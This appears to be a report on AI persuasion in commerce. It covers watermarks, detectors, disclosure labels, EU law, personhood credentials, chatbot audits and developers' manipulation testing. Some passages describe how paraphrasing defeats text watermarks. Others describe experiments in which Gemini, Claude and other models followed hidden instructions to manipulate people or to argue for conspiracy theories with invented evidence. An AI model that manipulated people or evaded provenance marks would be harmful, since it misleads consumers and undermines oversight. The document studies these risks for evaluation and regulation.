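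If someone edits the brochure with a program that follows the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one. After any other edit, the hash no longer matches the file. Nobody can realistically forge a signature without the key, but a record can still be false if the signer lied in it or someone stole the key.

More often, there is no record. An exact copy of a file keeps its record, but screenshots and text pasted into an email lose it, and many websites strip it from uploads. A missing record is weak evidence of fraud. If 10% of genuine messages carry a record and no fakes do, a missing record raises the odds of a fake by only 11%. Records work just as well with a new AI model, as long as the company that runs it signs the output.

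A valid record shows the customer that the shop published the brochure and that nobody has changed it since. The brochure may still leave out the laptop's trouble with long videos, and the shop doesn't have to mention its commission from the maker. The record may help her more after the sale, because the shop can't deny that it promised fourteen hours of battery life.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but software can detect. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known method. An LLM writes one token at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. It then makes the green ones more likely.

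Suppose the model has written "The laptop is" and is considering four words. The software triples the weight of the green words and rescales the total to 100%:

| Next word | Colour | Usual chance | Chance with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | red | 40% | 22% |
| portable | green | 30% | 50% |
| slim | red | 20% | 11% |
| compact | green | 10% | 17% |

Any of the four words makes sense, so the reader notices nothing. But someone with the key can work out which tokens in a message are green and count them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked message of 200 tokens will have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.1. Suppose a watermarked message has 140. That is 5.7 standard deviations above the average for unmarked messages, and fewer than one in 100 million of them would have that many by chance.

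The watermark survives copying and pasting because it is in the words themselves. Editing weakens it. Each token's colour depends on the token before it, so replacing one token disturbs two pairs. If 70% of tokens are green in untouched text and a share *s* of the pairs survives editing, the expected score in standard deviations is

0.4 × *s* × √(number of tokens).

| Length | Untouched | Half the pairs survive | A quarter survive |
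|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 200 tokens | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 800 tokens | 11.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

If the detector flags scores above 4, it will wrongly flag about one human-written message in 30,000, or somewhat more in practice because real text repeats phrases. At that threshold, it will usually catch a 200-token message only if the message has barely been edited. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch more edited messages but wrongly flag about one human-written message in 44.

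Watermarks work best when people aren't trying to hide their use of AI. Paraphrasing watermarked text with a model that doesn't add one removes the watermark almost entirely, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. A company can use the same key for its next model, but that key can't detect another company's watermark.

### Detectors that work without a watermark

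AI-text detectors work without help from the model's maker. Some measure how predictable each word is to an LLM, since AI writing tends to use more predictable words than human writing does. Others are trained to tell the two apart using large collections of both. A detector can flag human writing as AI (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative).

Good detectors of AI text are now much more accurate than their reputation suggests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text disguised by "humaniser" programs. It was the only one able to keep false positives to 0.5% without missing a lot of AI text.

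Some people are also good at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use LLMs for writing to judge whether 300 articles were written by humans or AI, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one. Recruiters in the Dutch cover-letter experiment did no better than guessing, but they may have had less experience with LLMs, and the students had often mixed their own writing with ChatGPT's.

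A small difference in a detector's false-positive rate can greatly change how many applicants an employer wrongly suspects. Suppose she receives 1,000 letters, AI wrote 170 of them, and her detector catches 95% of those. She would wrongly suspect about four applicants if the false-positive rate were 0.5%, but about 42, or one in five of those flagged, if it were 5%.

Those errors may also be more common for some writers than for others. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Detectors have improved since then, but one with a low overall error rate could still have a high rate for second-language writers, so an employer would need to know the rate for that group.

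A new model is a bigger problem for detectors than for watermarks or signed records. A detector trained on older models may miss text from newer ones until its makers retrain it, and the 2025 tests came before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. Copying text doesn't affect a detector's result, but editing makes the text harder to classify, partly because the right answer is no longer clear. If an applicant drafts a letter and an LLM rewrites half the sentences, an employer who wants to know how much the applicant cares about the job learns little from a verdict of "AI".

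### What readers do when they learn that AI is involved

Even an accurate label might not change what readers believe. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an AI, others saw one attributing it to a human, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on that shift, on how accurate participants thought the messages were, or on whether they intended to share them.

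Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not overlooked it. They apparently thought the author's identity had little bearing on whether the policy was a good idea. That is reasonable if the message gives facts and arguments that readers can judge for themselves, though readers in such experiments seldom check the facts.

In other studies, believing that a message came from AI made people more open to it. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants all read the same argument against their own position, but some thought a person had written it and others thought AI had. Those who thought AI had written it were more receptive. In one experiment they were also more willing to share the argument and look for more information, and in another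 they felt less hostile towards the other side. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

Tomaino and Jung found that people argue back less and change their minds more when they think they are talking to AI. The discussions were about matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. In pilot studies, people had described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having a fixed one, which helps explain why participants argued less.

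Sales calls produced the opposite result. In the 2019 loan-renewal experiment by Luo and colleagues, customers who learned at the start that they were talking to a chatbot bought far less. They were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Purchases fell less when the disclosure came later or the customer had used AI before.

These results can all be true, because disclosure affects both who keeps listening and how the message affects them:

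sales = share of people who hear the offer out × share of those listeners who buy.

Suppose half of customers listen to an undisclosed chatbot and 10% of those listeners buy, so 5% of all customers buy. With disclosure, only a tenth of customers listen, but they argue less and 12% of them buy. The share of all customers who buy falls to 1.2%, a drop of 76%, even though the chatbot persuades listeners better. Gallegos and colleagues and Tomaino and Jung mainly measured the effect on listeners, because people who sign up for a study have already agreed to listen, whereas Luo and colleagues called customers who had not asked to be called.

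The effect of a label also depends on which outcome is measured. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, especially compared with arguments they attributed to a human expert. In another experiment, revealing AI authorship lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their opinion of the advice or their intention to use it. In a third, disclosure made little difference to the effect of messages tailored to the reader's personality.

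The penalty in Luo's experiment also seems a poor guide to shops in 2026, since the sales chatbot Javo increased revenue without hiding that it was AI. But Tannenbaum compared Javo with no chatbot, not with a version that hid that it was AI, so disclosure may still have lost the shop some sales. A shop in the EU can no longer lawfully test a version that hides this, unless customers would find it obvious that they were talking to AI.

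A notice about motives may protect customers better than one about authorship. People were less persuaded by ChatGPT when DiGiuseppe and Robison told them it was biased against their side. An "AI" label doesn't disclose bias, and it may lower a customer's guard if she assumes that AI isn't being used to sell her anything. Telling her that the shop uses the chatbot to sell its products would correct that assumption, but she still wouldn't know which facts the chatbot had left out. This may be why the "Sponsored" label and warning in the e-book study made so little difference.

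### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU has made some of these disclosures compulsory. Article 50 of its AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) sets out four duties:

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
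|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and AI agents | Tell people they are dealing with AI | It is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate content | Add marks that software can read, and make them detectable | Standard editing, such as correcting grammar |
| Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by physical traits | Tell the people affected | – |
| Deployers of deepfakes, or of AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Label the content visibly | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for |

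There are also exceptions for law enforcement. All four duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. As of December 2026, the marking duty covers both old and new systems. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

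A shop's chatbot must therefore identify itself as AI by the start of the conversation. Calling it an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions is not enough, according to the European Commission. One clear notice is usually enough, but the chatbot will probably have to repeat it where users are more likely to be misled, as in financial advice or complaints handling. An AI agent that negotiates or buys something must also disclose whom it acts for, which helps the other side much more than knowing that it is software. But an employee who uses AI to draft a reply need not mention the AI if she properly reviews the reply and sends it herself.

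Most of the messages that make AI persuasion a problem for markets and organisations need no visible label. The guidelines exempt private correspondence, internal company documents and ordinary advertising, but not advertising claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. An LLM can therefore write a cover letter, a budget memo or a laptop advertisement without the reader being told. Newspaper articles are also exempt if an editor has checked their substance, including the facts. This makes sense because readers gain more from having an editor who takes responsibility for errors than from knowing which software wrote the first draft.

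The marking duty is broader because it applies to what the AI system produces, whatever the user does with it. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the part for providers.

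Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code generally calls for at least two layers of marking, such as signed data attached to a file and a watermark. Free-form text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry attached data, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) doesn't need one. The average Freelancer.com proposal from before ChatGPT, at 89 words, would therefore have been exempt. The Dutch students' letters, at 430 words, would have needed a watermark, but the students' edits would have weakened it.

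An employer can in principle check a letter with each AI company's detection tool, which must normally be free. She may have to try the tools one by one, because companies that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work together. Companies can also keep logs of their output and compare a suspicious text with them. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code describes logging as better suited to text than to pictures or sound, but not sufficient on its own. Logging would also mean storing what people asked the model to write.

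IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed data. It also says no existing marking technique meets all four of the law's requirements: effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. The law requires only what is technically feasible, so a company can comply by using a watermark that a determined user could remove.

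The marks also don't identify who sent a message. The European Commission describes them as showing how content was made, not who made it, and companies should not process information about the creator to mark it. That protects someone who uses AI to write an anonymous complaint about her employer. But an air quality board could run 20,000 comments through a perfect detector and still not know whether the named residents had sent them.

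### Proof that a sender is a real person

Identity checks answer that question but create a record of who wrote what. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a way to prove that a sender is a real person without revealing which one:

1. A government office or another trusted body checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential from it.
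2. It issues a signed digital credential, which she keeps on her phone together with a secret number.
3. When a website asks for proof, her phone shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
4. Her phone also combines the secret number with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. She always gets the same pseudonym on that website, but a different one everywhere else.

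An air quality board could use the pseudonyms to accept one comment per person without learning anyone's name. This would limit mass submissions more fairly than a fee, because residents would pay nothing to comment. To submit 20,000 comments, a campaign would need 20,000 people or borrowed credentials. If people rented out their credentials for $2 each, the campaign would pay $40,000, far more than the cost of writing the comments.

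The board would still not know who wrote the comments. A real resident can approve a letter that she has barely read, and a company like CiviClick can find thousands of residents willing to do so. A credential from a national office would show that its holder lives near Los Angeles only if it recorded her region, and every extra detail makes her easier to identify. Most fraudsters are also real people, so they can use their own credentials.

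How much privacy people lose depends on the design. The issuer has to identify everyone at least once, and a list of who holds a credential could be sensitive if only some people want one. Biometric schemes, such as World's iris scans, don't require a passport, but they rely on a part of the body that people can't replace if the data leak. In a badly designed system, the issuer and a website could combine their records to link pseudonyms to names. Even in a well-designed one, all of a person's comments on a website share one pseudonym, so a single comment that reveals who they are could identify them as the author of the rest.

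That risk would matter most to people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting fraud. Someone without documents or a phone might be unable to take part, as with the CFPB's phone checks. A website could reduce both problems by accepting credentials from several issuers, but then one person could get a credential from each issuer and comment once with each.

AI agents make a strict test of personhood harder to justify, because a customer may want software to shop or complain for her. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold electronic proof of an agent's identity and permissions. A shop could then check that a real customer had authorised the purchase, even with no person present. The proof would have to reveal only the permission, or every shop the agent contacted would also learn the customer's name.

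## Audits, limits on false claims and legal duties

A customer may know that a real shop runs the chatbot she is talking to without knowing whether it describes the shop's laptops fairly. An audit, which is a systematic test of how a system behaves, can show whether it does. Auditors can work either from outside or with the operator's records.

### What an audit has to establish

An auditor needs to know a chatbot's instructions, the incentives behind it, what it told different customers, and whether they chose differently as a result. Reading the instructions alone can mislead her. For example, Meta trained its advertising model to write text that people click on, with no reward for accuracy, and she could not learn that from its instructions.

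| Subject | What an outsider can learn | What takes the operator's records |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Guesses based on the chatbot's behaviour | The exact text and its past versions |
| Incentives | Prices and sponsorship labels | Commissions, sales targets and what the model's training rewarded |
| What it told whom | Answers to test customers | Conversations with real customers |
| Outcomes | Choices by paid volunteers | Sales, returns and complaints |

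Outside testers have to choose their questions carefully. The laptop shop's chatbot mentions weaknesses only when asked, so a tester who asks about long videos will get an honest answer and may conclude that the shop is behaving well. She has to pose as a customer who doesn't know to ask, then compare the chatbot's answer with independent reviews.

An LLM can cheaply play hundreds of customers in an audit, but the results may not match what real customers see. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in conversations with people. Simulated customers also can't show whether real ones would change their minds.

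The auditor can solve some of these problems with the operator's records if she picks the sample of conversations herself. But even complete records show only what customers did under the instructions they got. She needs an experiment to learn what they would have done under different instructions.

### How many conversations an audit needs

Suppose the shop's chatbot shows each customer five laptops. For the audit, the shop's software picks one of the five at random as the sponsored laptop, as in the e-book study. It also randomly assigns each customer to the chatbot with its usual sales instructions or to the same chatbot told to describe every laptop neutrally. If position on the page has no effect, about 20% of buyers in the neutral group will choose the sponsored laptop.

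The auditor wants to detect a rise to 25%. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The usual formula for the number of buyers in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The two numbers in the first bracket are the bell-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The audit therefore needs about 2,200 conversations that end in a choice. Comparing the sales group with the expected 20% would take only about 530 conversations, but then the auditor could not tell whether the sales talk or the laptop's position had caused the rise.

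Most conversations in a real shop don't end in a purchase. In the study by Fang and colleagues, about 7.3% of customers with a chatbot at a large online retailer bought something. At that rate, 2,200 purchases would take about 30,000 conversations. The auditor would also have to check whether the sales instructions changed how many people bought, because if they did, she might be comparing different kinds of buyers.

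Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 20% to 21%, would take about 51,000 choices. A big retailer might collect these quickly, but an outsider who paid volunteers £12 an hour for ten-minute conversations would have to spend about £100,000, compared with about £4,400 for the 5-point test. She also can't randomise sponsorship in someone else's shop. She could build a copy, but would have to guess the chatbot's instructions.

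To show that customers lost out, the auditor would need to compare what they bought with what they said they wanted, or look at returns and complaints, because a shift in choices doesn't prove it.

### How developers test models before release

A shop writes its chatbot's instructions, but the company that developed the underlying model largely determines what the model can do and which instructions it will refuse. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets formal thresholds. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could add to severe, large-scale harm. Google then has to prepare a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body has to approve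 any public release.

Google describes the threshold as exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches it, because it expects the harm to come fairly slowly and society to be able to defend itself. Google can also take into account any rival models that are equally capable and less well protected. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework, objects that it relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The threshold is also too high to cover most commercial persuasion. For example, a chatbot that persuaded thousands of people to buy slightly worse laptops would probably not reach it.

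Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro for a 2026 paper on harmful manipulation, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the choice with Gemini, which was secretly instructed to favour one fund, while others read cards that favoured one. Participants could then stake a small bonus on their choice. The other studies covered public policies and fictional food supplements.

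The researchers gave two versions of Gemini the same secret goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other not to deceive anyone. Both versions changed more people's minds about policies and investments than the cards did, and both led more people to stake their bonus. The results for supplements were mixed. Without the manipulative instructions, Gemini was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had.

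In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version, yet the two were about equally persuasive. The manipulative instructions did help in two of the other comparisons, one about investments and one about supplements. An auditor who only counts manipulative tactics could therefore misjudge how much a chatbot influences people. She also can't assume that a result from one country applies in another, since results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

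These studies measure persuasion of every kind. Someone who moved money to the steady fund because Gemini gave her a good reason counts the same as someone who moved it because Gemini frightened her. The researchers also kept the stakes low for ethical reasons, so the results don't show how people would behave with their life savings.

Google still tests for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section of about 14 pages on the subject, which covers tests by Google and by outsiders. The report's part on how well safeguards resist misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

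OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its counterpart to Google's framework, went the other way: it cut the dangers it formally tracks to three and dropped persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was also missing from the framework's list of dangers for further research. He quotes OpenAI's explanation that it already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards. A ban on political manipulation does little to protect someone buying a laptop or a pension, and a rule about use doesn't measure how persuasive a model can be.

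Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Testing only the original model can miss gains in persuasiveness, as it would have when Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model much more persuasive by adding a second model trained to pick its best replies.

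OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 because one of its models had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. As of 17 November, persuasion had not returned to the framework's tracked categories. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for its newest models, lists these as biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

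Public institutes have also studied persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute took part in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared many companies' models on the same opinion scale. Most of the models were already on the market, so the results can guide regulators and later developers but could not have stopped their release.

Anyone with access to a model can test whether it will try to persuade people of harmful things. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for acts such as joining a terrorist group or abusing children. The newest GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Google had already adopted its manipulation threshold, but that threshold covers how much harm a model could do, so a model can stay below it and still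 comply with almost all such requests.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

A model that refuses to promote terrorism may still promote falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (rated between 25 and 75 on a scale where 100 is definitely true). They then discussed it with an LLM randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An AI fact-checker with web search judged about nine in ten of the theories false.

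In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. The model raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be chance. Ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference.

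The truth did have one advantage, which was that it produced large shifts more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants in both experiments thought the AI that argued for the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. A company that monitored only customer ratings could therefore fail to notice that its chatbot was misleading customers.

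In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, 5.9% of its claims were false, down from 22.8%, and it raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9. Its arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory, but with only 64% of its previous effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop in persuasive effect largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply, but their figures imply that these account for a little under half of the drop and weaker arguments for the rest.

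The comparison between the second and third experiments is not randomised, because the researchers recruited separate groups, and people in the third were about 11 years younger on average. But age made no reliable difference to how much people changed their minds, and the arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both groups. The instruction is therefore the most likely cause of the difference between the experiments.

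The fourth experiment compared four newer models. The researchers left the companies' own safeguards in place but again gave the models permission to invent evidence. These are the results when they told the models to argue for the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Its supporting claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
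| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a developer can build a powerful model that usually resists instructions to mislead people. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always complied, although the Claude model that Kowal and colleagues tested had refused nearly all requests on extreme topics. A shop's customers are much more likely to encounter ordinary falsehoods than terrorist propaganda, so tests on extreme topics are a poor guide to how well a model's safeguards would protect them.

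People were more careful about what they would say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Among those who heard the case against their theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, that share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and even the largest rise could have been due to chance.

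### True statements that mislead

Even under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues describe it as choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice called paltering. In the second experiment, they looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. When GPT-4o argued for the theory in these conversations, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all conversations in which it argued for the theory.

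An accuracy rule applies to each statement a chatbot makes, so it doesn't cover facts the chatbot leaves out. In the earlier example with three facts, two true statements made a false claim more believable, and a fact-checker would have approved both.

The rule would probably protect shoppers less than it protected people in these experiments. GPT-4o often changed sides because accurate facts count against most conspiracy theories. But most accurate facts about a decent laptop favour it, so a sales chatbot can follow the rule and still leave out the slowdown. The persuasive chatbots in the e-book study rarely gave demonstrably false praise, so a ban on false claims would have changed little in that study.

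A stricter rule would require the chatbot to mention any fact likely to change the customer's decision. Someone would then have to decide which facts those are, and the shop has an interest in keeping the list short. The shop's return records could help identify them. If many buyers send the laptop back because it can't handle long videos, the shop would struggle to argue that this limitation doesn't matter to customers.

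### Prohibitions and consumer law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under one of the Act's recitals, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. A chatbot that tricked a confused pensioner into a ruinous investment might meet the test for significant harm, but one that persuaded someone to buy a laptop that edits video slowly probably would not.

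General consumer law covers much more of what sales chatbots do, because it doesn't require harm on that scale. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading omissions as well as lies. A seller breaks the rule by leaving out something the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. The directive makes some allowance for limited space, but sellers can seldom rely on it when they use a chatbot. The laptop shop's instruction to leave out weaknesses could therefore be unlawful even though everything the chatbot writes is true.

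US law is similar in this respect. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The commission counts an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. A practice that deceives no one can still be unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Consumers can't sue under the Act, but many state laws let them sue over similar conduct.

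It is hard to prove that sales instructions changed a particular buyer's choice. Suppose an audit finds that the instructions raised the share of buyers who chose a sponsored laptop from 20% to 25%. About five more buyers in every 100 chose it because of the instructions, but nobody can tell which five. A regulator could use the result as evidence against the shop, but an individual buyer would struggle to show that she was one of them.

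The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace the directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would keep the substance of the old rules but turn them into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The proposal would allow the Commission to investigate some widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. If they pass the law, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

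Article 10 of the proposal would ban traders from designing or running online interfaces in ways that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would apply to every trader with an online interface. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but only for online platforms, and it excludes practices covered by existing consumer or data protection law. The new ban's application to a chatbot's sales talk may depend on whether courts treat the chatbot's choice of words as part of how the trader runs its interface. The Commission could also add to a blacklist of banned designs without new legislation.

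The rules on tailoring are narrower. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data, such as health information. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves this out. A shop that inferred from a customer's messages that she was lonely or short of money would therefore be subject mainly to the general rules.

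*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved. If a seller's false listing misleads an agent, the customer may lose money without ever seeing the page, which makes rules about what deceives a consumer awkward to apply.

Consumer law also applies only to dealings between businesses and consumers, so it doesn't govern a cover letter to an employer, a budget memo or a comment to an air quality board.

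### A duty of loyalty and assistants that check claims

Lawyers and trustees have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the interests of the people they act for ahead of their own. A legislature could impose a similar duty on companies that run AI advisers. That duty would address the selective use of true statements more directly than an accuracy rule does. A travel assistant bound by it could not have recommended the more expensive sponsored flight in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, even if everything it wrote was true and it labelled the flight as sponsored.

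Such a duty would suit a general assistant or a shopping agent better than a shop's own chatbot, since customers expect a shop to promote its products. An assistant that can't favour sponsors earns less from them, so its operator may charge users or stop offering a free version. The user's interests are also not always obvious, for example when she asks for the cheapest laptop but describes work that it can't do. Courts would have to decide how far the assistant should follow her instructions and how far it should question them.

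Audits are still necessary under a duty of loyalty, because a biased recommendation can look reasonable in any one conversation. The bias may show up only when someone compares thousands of conversations. Audits can measure the bias but don't by themselves oblige the company to remove it, and they find problems after people have bought something.

Before buying, a customer can ask a second AI to check what the first one told her. Having GPT-6 Luna read a typical sales conversation and write a short assessment would cost well under a cent, not counting web searches.

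The experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that such checks can work. After each misleading conversation, participants learned that the AI might have lied, and a second AI chat corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The fourth experiment also gave this second chat to people who had heard the case against their theory, and their belief stayed at its new, lower level. The corrections therefore did more than make people distrust whatever they had just heard.

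A shopper's assistant would have a harder job. The correcting AI had the whole conversation and the first AI's secret instructions, and participants had to talk to it before they could leave. A customer would have to think to ask her assistant, which wouldn't know what the shop had told its chatbot to hide. The assistant can search for common complaints about the laptop, but it may find nothing if the product is new or only the shop has the records.

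The assistant also needs to be independent of the seller. If its operator earns a commission on the same laptop, the operator has a reason to have the assistant leave out the slowdown. A duty of loyalty might therefore do the most good if it applied to the assistants people use to check sellers' claims.
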